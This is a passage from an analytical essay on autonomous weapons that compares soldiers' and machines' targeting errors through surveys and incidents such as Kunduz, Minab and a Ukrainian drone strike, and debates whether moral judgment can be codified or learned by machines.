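A soldier who mistakes the pipe for a launcher has an excuse if he did everything one could reasonably expect in the time he had, but the excuse does not make the killing right. Sparrow considers a similar point about surrender, that a soldier must never attack someone who has surrendered, and that taking reasonable care affects only whether he is to blame if he does.

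This matters when an army decides how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. It could require the weapon to do as well as real soldiers, who are sometimes negligent, to do as well as soldiers who take every reasonable care, or to be nearly perfect. Sparrow does not choose between these standards, but he sees no reason to stop at human performance, since there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine can recognise things. A frightened soldier with two seconds to decide deserves some allowance for his limits, and it is hard to see why a machine should get the same. Still, if an army keeps a weapon in storage until it is nearly perfect and meanwhile sends soldiers who do worse than the weapon would, more people will be killed while trying to surrender.

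Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that talk of "honest errors" has wrongly excused people involved in American drone strikes that killed civilians. At the checkpoint, a guard who thinks little of the local people's lives may not bother to pick up his binoculars, and so mistake the pipe for a launcher. His belief is sincere and his mistake is empirical, but he does not deserve to be excused, because he made the mistake by not caring enough to look.

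Moral mistakes are harder to excuse than empirical ones. A soldier who sincerely believes he may shoot anyone who comes too close has usually had the chance to know better. Criminal law also accepts an honest mistake of fact as a defence far more readily than ignorance of the law. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who treat a weapon's unreliability as a breach of distinction misunderstand the principle. It forbids attacks that make civilians their object and attacks that are indiscriminate in nature. On this wording, a guard who shot a farmer he took for an insurgent has a defence that a guard who knowingly shot a farmer does not. Armies may still punish people for errors that are not crimes. *Mistakes in War* (2024) reports that the US military disciplined sixteen service members over the bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but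 concluded that no war crime had occurred.

A soldier who simply misses deserves blame for taking the shot if he skipped his training or fired from a distance beyond his skill, as Devitt's novice archer might.

The weapon itself can misidentify a pipe without being careless, just as a thermometer can be wrong without believing anything. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that such machines cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes", because they inherit their goals from people. If a weapon shoots farmers for coming too close, any blame belongs to those who wrote, tested or approved the rule it followed. The farmers' families might be able to claim compensation without identifying anyone to blame. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) holds that a state is always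 responsible for the effects of the autonomous weapons it deploys, through the commander who authorises their use.

To prevent further deaths, an army has to know what kind of mistake it made. Better cameras and a closer look reduce empirical mistakes, and target practice and repairs reduce practical ones. Moral mistakes require new orders, different training or a rewritten rule. The wrong remedy can make things worse. For example, a guard that shoots anyone within a hundred metres will kill more farmers if the army gives it sharper eyesight and a steadier aim. Machines' clearest advantages are in seeing and aiming, but these save innocent people only if the machine also has the right rule about whom to shoot.

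### An honest error and a flawed rule

At one checkpoint, a careful soldier mistakes the pipe a farmer is carrying for a launcher and kills him. At another, an autonomous weapon correctly identifies a deaf farmer's pipe, but kills him because its rule is to fire at anyone who keeps walking after two shouted warnings.

The soldier can say that she would never have fired if she had known what he was carrying. This excuse doesn't apply to the weapon, which correctly classified the object as a pipe and fired anyway. If its engineers never thought of deaf people, they can say that they would have written a different rule if they had, but their excuse is weaker than the soldier's because they had months to think and she had seconds. If they did think of deaf people and kept the rule because few deaf people use the road, they have no excuse, and what they did is worse than the soldier's error.

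The two deaths also differ in what is likely to follow. The soldier may never make that error again, whereas every weapon with the same software will shoot the next deaf person who walks up to it. If the army uses the software at two hundred checkpoints and a deaf person comes to one of them each month, twelve people will die in a year unless somebody notices the fault. Once engineers find it, however, they can correct all two hundred weapons at once. Soldiers repeat mistakes too, and theirs are harder to correct. Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. The known ways of correcting such biases require slow, deliberate reasoning, and soldiers in combat rarely have time for it.

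A soldier's honest error and a flawed rule in an autonomous weapon can cause the same death, and neither is always worse than the other. The soldier is usually less to blame than engineers who knew about the flaw, but not necessarily less than engineers who tested the rule thoroughly and missed one case. When an army is choosing between a soldier and the weapon, blame matters less than whether anyone has found and corrected the flaw.

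## What is known about how often soldiers and machines err

Danaher invented the 20% and 5% in his example. Replacing them with real figures would require a record of every attack by soldiers and machines, and a finding on whether each target was permissible. The available evidence is much less complete, consisting of surveys of American troops, inquiries into individual disasters and, since the summer of 2026, an investigation of a drone that chose its own target.

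### Arkin's standard and his ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, compares autonomous weapons with soldiers as they actually behave. He does not believe a machine will ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but he is convinced machines can do better than soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes his standard as performing better than the average human soldier. A machine that met this standard would still kill some people wrongfully, but Arkin thinks it would be worth building because fewer civilians would die.

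Some of Arkin's reasons for optimism concern empirical mistakes. Machines can carry radar that penetrates walls and combine information from many sources before firing. They also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin says this may have contributed to an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Other reasons concern moral mistakes. Machines need not feel the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes, and a robot serving alongside soldiers could report any crimes it observed.

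Arkin's best reason is that a machine does not have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether a farmer's pipe is a rocket launcher may die if it is, whereas a machine can wait because the army would lose only equipment. Even a machine with worse eyesight than the soldier might therefore kill fewer farmers. The advantage shrinks, though, if the machine is guarding people, who may die while it waits.

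To prevent unlawful attacks, Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks each shot proposed by the weapon's other software against stored constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's orders about when its troops may use force. It blocks any shot that would break a constraint, and another component, the "responsibility advisor", shows the operator the reason. Communications of the ACM reports that two people would then have to sign off before the robot could use its weapon, and that military lawyers would receive a message for later review.

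The governor might stop a weapon from applying a bad rule, but it cannot correct a misidentified target. If the camera software classifies the farmer's pipe as a launcher, the governor will check whether the weapon may fire at a man with a launcher, and may well approve. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems", along with translating the law into a form that machines can use. He calls his design very preliminary. Nearly all the evidence in his paper is about soldiers, so even if he is right about how badly they behave, it does not follow that a machine would behave better.

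### The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin relies mainly on a survey reported in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commander of the multinational force in Iraq had requested it, and the team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The survey mainly covered the troops' mental health, but for the first time it included questions about ethics. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and held focus groups, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). Respondents rated their agreement with statements about civilians and said how often they had done certain things.

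In the results Arkin quotes, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or to get important information. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property.

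In Arkin's figures, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines also did not agree that they would report someone in their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that only 581 of 1,320 soldiers (44%) said they would, which leaves 56% who did not. On either figure, an army that depends on soldiers to report each other will miss many wrongful killings, so its official records probably understate them.

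None of these percentages is a rate of wrongful targeting. The survey asked soldiers whether they had insulted people, damaged property or struck anyone, and whether their unit modified or ignored the rules of engagement. A soldier who had mistaken a pipe for a launcher and killed a farmer could truthfully answer no to every question. The survey missed most empirical mistakes, the kind machines seem most likely to reduce. It also did not count opportunities for misconduct. Of the soldiers, 6% had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant at least once, but the number of Iraqis each soldier met may have ranged from a handful to hundreds.

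Soldiers' attitudes are even weaker evidence of how often they err, because people often do not act on their attitudes. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official says that troops who had hostile thoughts about noncombatants did not mistreat them. The survey gives little support for that claim, since one respondent in ten admitted mistreating someone or damaging property. But it also does not show that the 17% who wanted to treat all noncombatants as insurgents shot at them.

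The survey supports Arkin's point about emotion. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to report mistreating noncombatants. Losing a team member was also associated with more violations, and a machine would not take revenge for such a loss because it does not grieve.

Some of Arkin's older evidence is harder to use. He cites a study of Vietnam in which every man who had been in heavy combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants. This result counts witnesses together with killers, so one murder seen by thirty men would add all thirty to the total. He also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned those interviews, but if the figure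 is even roughly right, it counts partly against Arkin, because a reluctance to shoot must sometimes save people whom a machine would kill.

### Can training improve the human record?

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even with training, to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle. Warner and colleagues found that training could make a difference. After a 2007 survey produced results much like those of 2006, an American general in Iraq ordered a new course for all his troops. Officers and sergeants showed their own subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and discussed with them what the soldiers on screen should have done. The course took 60 to 90 minutes.

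The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the course with 421 from the same brigade surveyed three months after it. The proportion who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the proportion willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

There was no untrained brigade for comparison, so a lull in the fighting might explain some of the improvement. Soldiers who had just learned the right answers may also have become more careful about what they admitted. Still, if an hour of discussion had even half its apparent effect, training can lower the human error rate. An army considering autonomous weapons should therefore compare them with the best-trained soldiers it could send instead, who may do much better than the average soldier of 2006.

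### My Lai, Kunduz and Kabul

Official inquiries into single attacks give a better idea of why soldiers kill the wrong people. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, most of them women, children and old men. The Army's inquiry, under Lieutenant General William Peers, found that the troops expected to meet enemy fighters after hearing that the civilians would have left for market. The briefing was wrong, but it does not explain the massacre. Soldiers who shot small children at close range could see whom they were shooting, so their failure was moral.

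In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. Their instruments directed them to an open field, so they settled on a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The military's inquiry blamed human errors made worse by failures of equipment and procedure. The central mistake was empirical, since the crew did not know that the building was a hospital. But the inquiry also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, so the lack of correct information may not have been the only cause.

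An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack, and mistook the containers of water he loaded into it for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. This was an empirical mistake, much like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin hopes machines will avoid.

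Disasters that lead to famous inquiries are not a random sample of wrongful attacks. The American research organisation CNA (2018) drew instead on its long experience of analysing military operations. It complained that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had discussed risk in largely theoretical terms. It also complained that many participants regarded human control, especially over the final decision to fire, as a cure-all. Human control over that decision did not prevent the killings at My Lai, in Kunduz and in Kabul.

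Defenders of autonomous weapons cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan. This supports Arkin's argument more than the Iraq survey does, because it concerns deaths and injuries, and the kind of mistake that better sensors might prevent. But because the estimate is a share of casualties, it does not show how often soldiers misidentified people. If they identified a thousand people correctly for each one they got wrong, a machine would have to be very accurate to improve on them.

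### The school in Minab and software that advises people

Some military software only organises information for people, who then choose the targets. Its record is not evidence of how well an autonomous weapon would perform. It can still contribute to wrongful attacks, and a recent one in Iran was among the deadliest in decades.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football field the following year. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system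 not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

The planners used Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped them do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own.

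The planners took a school for a military site, which seems to be an empirical mistake but may also have been a moral one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. If that is true, the commanders knew they might be wrong and accepted too high a risk for the people on the ground.

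The strike on the school in Minab complicates the comparison between soldiers and machines. People chose the target, so the strike counts as a human error, but they might have checked more carefully without software they trusted too much. If an autonomous missile had relied on the same database, it would have flown to the same building, unless its designers had also given it a way to detect children and a rule to turn away.

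### Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

The best-documented failure of an autonomous weapon happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of it. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no radio link to an operator. In two of them, investigators found a minicomputer of a type that sells from $249, and they could read the unencrypted code that specified what to attack. One drone most likely picked out the station's propane tanks, but it missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three.

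If the investigators are right about the propane tanks, the drone made a practical mistake, because it selected the kind of object its makers had trained it to select but missed. Whether anyone should have attacked a petrol station in a city is a question about the decision of the people who sent the drone.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. There may have been earlier ones. Investigators could reconstruct this attack because the wreckage contained a readable computer, whereas a drone that killed a farmer in a field near the front might leave no such evidence.

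Calculating an error rate from one known failure requires knowing how many such drones have flown. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, notes that there are no reliable estimates of how many are in use. Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons on fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said that those tests had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. His account may be biased, since he was describing his own country's weapons during a war.

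Other Ukrainian figures are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Usually, an operator designates the target and software steers the drone through the last seconds, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Such a drone is semiautonomous, so its software can't be blamed or praised for the choice of target. Successful strikes could also have risen tenfold because Ukraine launched ten times as many drones, with no change in how often they succeeded.

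In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The tests were demanding on aim, but they do not show whether the drones would have avoided attacking a civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's lorry.

The International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that developers argue drones which choose their own targets can be more precise than human pilots in battle. They train the software on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". Precision in recognising these categories would not protect civilians, because "person" includes them.

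### Why no single error rate exists

The share of a weapon's targets who are civilians depends on the mix of fighters and civilians around it. Suppose a machine correctly identifies 95% of the fighters it sees, mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters, and attacks everyone it identifies as a fighter. Near a front line, it sees 900 fighters and 100 civilians. It attacks 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so fewer than 1% of its targets are civilians. In a town, it sees 100 fighters and 900 civilians. It attacks 95 fighters and 45 civilians, so almost a third of its targets are civilians, although the machine is the same. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so a comparison is misleading if the soldiers' figures come from towns and the machine's from a front line.

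The type of target also matters. Wood points out that military aircraft fly much faster than airliners, and that warships have no civilian counterparts that a weapon could reasonably mistake for them. An anti-tank weapon, however, may attack heavy construction vehicles. He also imagines a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He supposes it would kill three to five of the five to ten civilian workers in an enemy headquarters, but none in a barracks with no civilian staff.

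Some targets also give an attacker more time to check. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* contrasts two American errors of the 1990s. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade should have involved little uncertainty, because the intended target was known and could not move. The American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq during Operation Provide Comfort faced an unknown, moving object. According to the article, autonomous weapons cannot yet handle decisions about unknown, moving targets. If armies therefore assign the easier targets to autonomous weapons and the harder ones to soldiers, the machines' record will look better than it should.

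Weather and distance can also make a machine less reliable. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error that endangers civilians or its own side. The enemy will also try to make the machine fail. Once enemy soldiers learn that a weapon attacks anything shaped like a tank, they will build wooden tanks, and earlier tests would then overstate how well the weapon performs.

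At least one comparison has tested people and software on the same task. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software, and under 30% for Maven in snow. Those figures are old by the standards of image recognition. Maven is also advisory software, and the task covered only one step in targeting. Neither the soldiers nor Maven had to decide whether to attack. Arkin's paper, the Army's surveys and the reports from Ukraine do not compare soldiers and autonomous weapons on the same targeting decisions.

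A fair test would put soldiers and machines in the same scenes, with the same mixture of fighters, civilians and people trying to surrender, and would count the attackers they let through as well as the people they wrongly shot. But it could not reproduce the fear, exhaustion and grief that Arkin blames for much of what soldiers do wrong, so the soldiers would probably do better in the test than in a war. The machines might also do better, unless the people playing the enemy had weeks to study them and tried hard to fool them.

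## Whether moral judgment can be written as rules or learned by a machine

Suppose an army ran such a test and the machines won. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would still have an objection, the first of the two they raised in 2015. They hold that a machine cannot exercise moral judgment at all, however often it picks the right target. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher sets out their argument as two premises and a conclusion:

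1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgment.

Most of the paper is about the second premise and, as Danaher notes, it treats the first as fairly obvious. The conclusion does not mention weapons, so the paper's objection to autonomous weapons also relies on the idea that anyone who fights in a war should be able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them.

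### McDowell on rules

The second premise is known as the anti-codifiability thesis, and its main supporters were not thinking about machines. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that every virtue depends on the others. Kind people attend to the feelings of others, but sometimes they ought to upset someone, for instance because somebody else has a right to what that person wants. To be kind in the right way, they must also notice when fairness matters more. McDowell concludes that the virtues are really a single ability to recognise what a situation requires. If so, engineers could not program mercy and fairness separately and expect each to work.

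McDowell thinks nobody could write this ability down as rules. Even a subtle author of a moral code will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, and not necessarily because the author has changed their mind. An officer drafting rules for a weapon might start by letting it fire at anyone who takes a direct part in the fighting. That rule would let it fire at the little girl who reported the American snipers' position, so the officer adds an exception for children. Then the officer thinks of a boy of fifteen aiming a rocket at a bus full of refugees, and allows the weapon to fire at children who are about to kill. But that could let it fire at a child whom someone has strapped into a bomb and who is begging for help. Each time, the officer finds the fault by using judgment that was not yet in the rules.

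This doesn't prove that the amendments would never end. McDowell says only that a complete code should look implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", and then attacks what he regards as the prejudice, the belief that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that someone could state. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both the rule the teacher had in mind and a different one. McDowell thinks teachers are still right to be confident that pupils will go on normally. In his view, their confidence rests on reactions that people share, including a sense of what is similar to what, and not on having detected a mechanism in the pupil's mind that guarantees the right answers.

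McDowell argues that if even arithmetic depends on shared human reactions, moral judgment is no less rational for depending on them openly. This argument is awkward to use against machines, because a pocket calculator shares none of our reactions and still adds 2 correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that this style of argument seems to apply wherever people use concepts, not only to morality. A further argument is needed to show that a machine can get sums right but not moral verdicts.

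### Dancy and Dreyfus

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, goes further than McDowell. In its boldest form, particularism claims that there are no defensible moral principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy bases it on the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should behave differently. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the act is a protest against a law that should not exist.

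War offers similar cases. Raised hands are normally a reason to hold fire, but when a squad raises its hands to get close enough to throw grenades, the raised hands are part of the evidence of an attack. This is a problem for the rule "never fire at anyone whose hands are up", and also for the weaker rule that raised hands always count to some extent against firing. Dancy rejects both kinds of rule as a basis for morality, though he allows that a few reasons may happen to count the same way in every situation.

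Dancy thinks that what a good moral judge knows is not a set of principles, and he compares it to knowing the meaning of "and". The word works differently in "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?", and he denies that all its uses share a core meaning. Competent speakers have a feel for the range of its uses and can cope with new ones. Dancy meant the comparison to explain human judgment, but it does not support the case against machines, because language models use "and" competently in all these ways without having been given a list of its uses.

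Purves and colleagues support their claim that machines cannot acquire uncodified judgment by citing Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent decades criticising research on artificial intelligence. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to work from a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit, intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions. A sergeant on patrol may sense that something is wrong with a street before she can say what. She may later realise that there were no children outside, but a rule about children would miss an ambush on a street where children were playing. Dreyfus's criticism was a serious problem for programs whose makers tried to write expertise down, but it has much less force against a system that learns patterns from examples, since its makers don't need to know what the sergeant noticed.

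### Can anyone state the principles?

Philosophers who think that morality depends on principles are called generalists. Most people start out as generalists of a sort. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Väyrynen observes that we learn not to hurt others and later recognise that this principle needs refining, because people may hurt an attacker in self-defence. People commonly think that some similar principle is correct.

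Generalists have a good reply to Dancy's holism. Even if a reason works differently in different cases, the differences may follow a rule. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Similarly, raised hands might be a reason to hold fire unless the person is using them to prepare an attack. Dancy answers that such principles, even if some were true, would be "cosmic accidents". Whether he is right depends on deeper questions about what goodness is, so holism alone doesn't settle whether moral reasons follow rules.

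Other generalists write the exceptions into the principle without listing them. Holton suggests that each principle contains a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides it in that case. For example, killing a farmer is wrong if he is a harmless civilian and "that's it". This may well be what people mean when they state moral rules, but it would not help a programmer much, because the hard part is knowing when "that's it" is true, and the clause provides no way to determine that.

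Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that if morality had no pattern, it would be hard to explain how wise people judge correctly in situations they have never met. In their view, this is possible only if a limited number of considerations matter, and a limited number of circumstances can cancel or change them in regular ways. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge overestimate wisdom, which may fail when circumstances are entirely new. Soldiers' records seem to support the critics, but the two philosophers are describing an ideal judge rather than an average one.

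Generalists can also explain why people with good moral judgment rarely think about principles. Native speakers of English can see that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could state the rule it breaks. Similarly, McDowell's kind person might be following principles without being able to state them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives a simpler reason to doubt generalism: brilliant philosophers have looked for true moral principles throughout history without reaching wide agreement on any. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people disagree about particular cases too. The dispute is unresolved, and caricature has made it more heated. *Virtues and rules* describes attacks on "mechanical" rules as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy.

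Even if the generalists are right, that might not help engineers much. Philosophers distinguish between a principle that explains why acts are right and one that people can use to decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but an investor who had only that advice would not know what to buy. If the true principle of morality were to maximise happiness, a weapon would still need some way to tell whether firing would do so. Madock reports a related argument from Purves and colleagues, who think that even someone with a complete list of moral rules would need a special kind of deliberation to apply them, and that a machine is incapable of it. Their claim that applying rules takes judgment has plenty of support, including from Kantians and utilitarians, who believe in principles.

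### Learning without a list

The first premise is easier to attack. Danaher objects that engineers do not have to write moral principles into a machine, because they can have it find patterns in a large set of sample cases. He also mentions copying a human brain in software, a technique still at an early stage. Learning from examples was already impressive when he wrote, and companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems that way.

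A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, uses a huge set of numbers to turn one piece of text into another. The numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish. Training software gives the model a passage, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this for trillions of words. The text includes novels, court judgments and quarrels about who treated whom badly, so a model that predicts it well must capture a good deal about what people praise and condemn.

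Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers. Finally, people or other AI systems score the model's answers to many questions, and the software adjusts the numbers again to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some companies write principles for the scorers to apply.

Parts of this process are codified, including the training software and any principles that the scorers use. But nobody writes a rule about sparing prisoners into the finished model. Its answer that shooting a prisoner is wrong would come from an enormous number of small adjustments, and its engineers may be unable to state a rule that predicts all its answers. Software that recognises objects in images learns in a similar way, from pictures that people have labelled. Someone who labels a kneeling man with a rifle beside him as "surrendering" has made a partly moral judgment about how much benefit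 of the doubt the man should get. The software learns from that judgment although nobody has stated it as a rule.

A trained model is itself a code in one sense, since a computer applies its numbers mechanically, but McDowell and Dancy use "codifiable" in a different sense. They argue that nobody could put moral judgment into principles that people can state and understand, which leaves open whether some computation could reach the same verdicts as a good judge. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It seems to follow that some true statement, perhaps a very long one, connects all the other facts to the moral ones. Both sides refuse to call this statement a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A trained model might approximate it without containing any principles.

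The 2015 argument therefore seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. If the word means "statable as principles", the second premise may be true, but learning systems give us good reason to doubt the first. If it means "computable", the first premise is true of any digital computer, but McDowell and Dancy have not given us reason to believe the second.

McDowell describes moral education in a way that resembles machine learning. A teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and the pupil then copes with new cases. He thinks it would be more mysterious if the pupil had to guess a hidden formula from so few lessons. But he adds that such teaching depends on a common human nature and shared forms of life. A machine has access to these only through text and photographs. It also needs far more examples than a child does, and there is less reason to expect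 it to go on as we would. Wittgenstein had to invent his pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then starts adding 4, but similar failures are familiar in trained machines, which can do well on everything that resembles their training data and then fail in a way no person would.

McDowell allows that knowledge of a physical mechanism could give us scientific grounds for not expecting strange behaviour. Engineers who understood a weapon's software well enough would have such grounds, but they understand learned software much less well than software they have written themselves. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that existing ways of programming ethics lead machines to interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. The rule "Never fire at anyone with raised hands" would be too strict. "Never fire at anyone who is reasonably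 regarded as out of the fight" would be too flexible, because nearly any attack could satisfy someone's idea of what is reasonable. Learning from examples may avoid both faults, but it would make the weapon unpredictable.

### How well language models judge

Several experiments have tested the moral judgments of language models. None involved weapons, but they give some idea of what learning from examples can achieve. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate ethical advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. On average, the raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, although the model had no list of principles. Still, the raters judged how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing may have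 impressed them.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found more worrying results in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared the answers with those of 285 people chosen to represent the American population. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would have better consequences, the models had a stronger preference than the people for doing nothing. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

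A weapon with this fault might output "no" both to the question of whether to fire and to the question of whether to hold fire. Human judgment depends on wording too, but the people in the experiment did not share this bias. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused the biases. When a machine learns moral judgment without written rules, it can learn something like a rule of preferring "no", which no engineer would have chosen.

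Both experiments looked mainly at what the models advised. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reason, because a moral dilemma may have several defensible answers. For 1,000 scenarios, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, such as identifying who might be harmed and weighing competing considerations. A model could reach an acceptable verdict and still lose marks for ignoring something important. Larger models did not reliably reason better, and neither did models with high scores in mathematics, programming and science.

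So an army could not infer good moral reasoning from general ability, and would have to test for it separately. Even a high score would leave some doubt, because a model can list sensible considerations that had little influence on its verdict. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in these experiments and may no longer have the same faults. But the experiments are already some evidence that a machine can give sensible moral advice without a list of principles.

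### A claim about every possible machine

Purves and colleagues admit that they may be wrong about morality or machines, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

This is logically consistent. A mathematician can be unsure whether a conjecture is true while being certain that, if it is true, no future discovery will make it false. But that certainty is not evidence for the conjecture. Danaher finds the anti-codifiability thesis plausible but is not certain of it, and he points out that claims about what artificial intelligence could never do tend to be disproven. A government that thinks the objection has an even chance of being sound should weigh it accordingly, and should not give it more weight because of the number of possible worlds it covers.

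The claim about machines is also less secure than the claim about morality. If "machine" means something that follows moral instructions its makers have written out, then perhaps no possible machine can exercise uncodified judgment, but a learning system is not a machine in that sense. If "machine" means anything people might build, it includes a working copy of a human brain, and defenders of the claim would have to explain why the copy lacks an ability that the original has.

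The authors might say that the machine would not be conscious. They do not commit to a view of what moral judgment requires, but they mention phenomenal consciousness (the capacity to have experiences), practical wisdom, and the capacity for wide reflective equilibrium, which involves adjusting one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together. They believe that a computer can have none of these. A language model can at least carry out the outward steps of reflective equilibrium, by revising a principle when someone gives it a counterexample. But no score on a test of verdicts would show whether a machine was conscious, so if anything can support a claim about every possible machine, consciousness is the most likely candidate.

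### The dilemma of 2016

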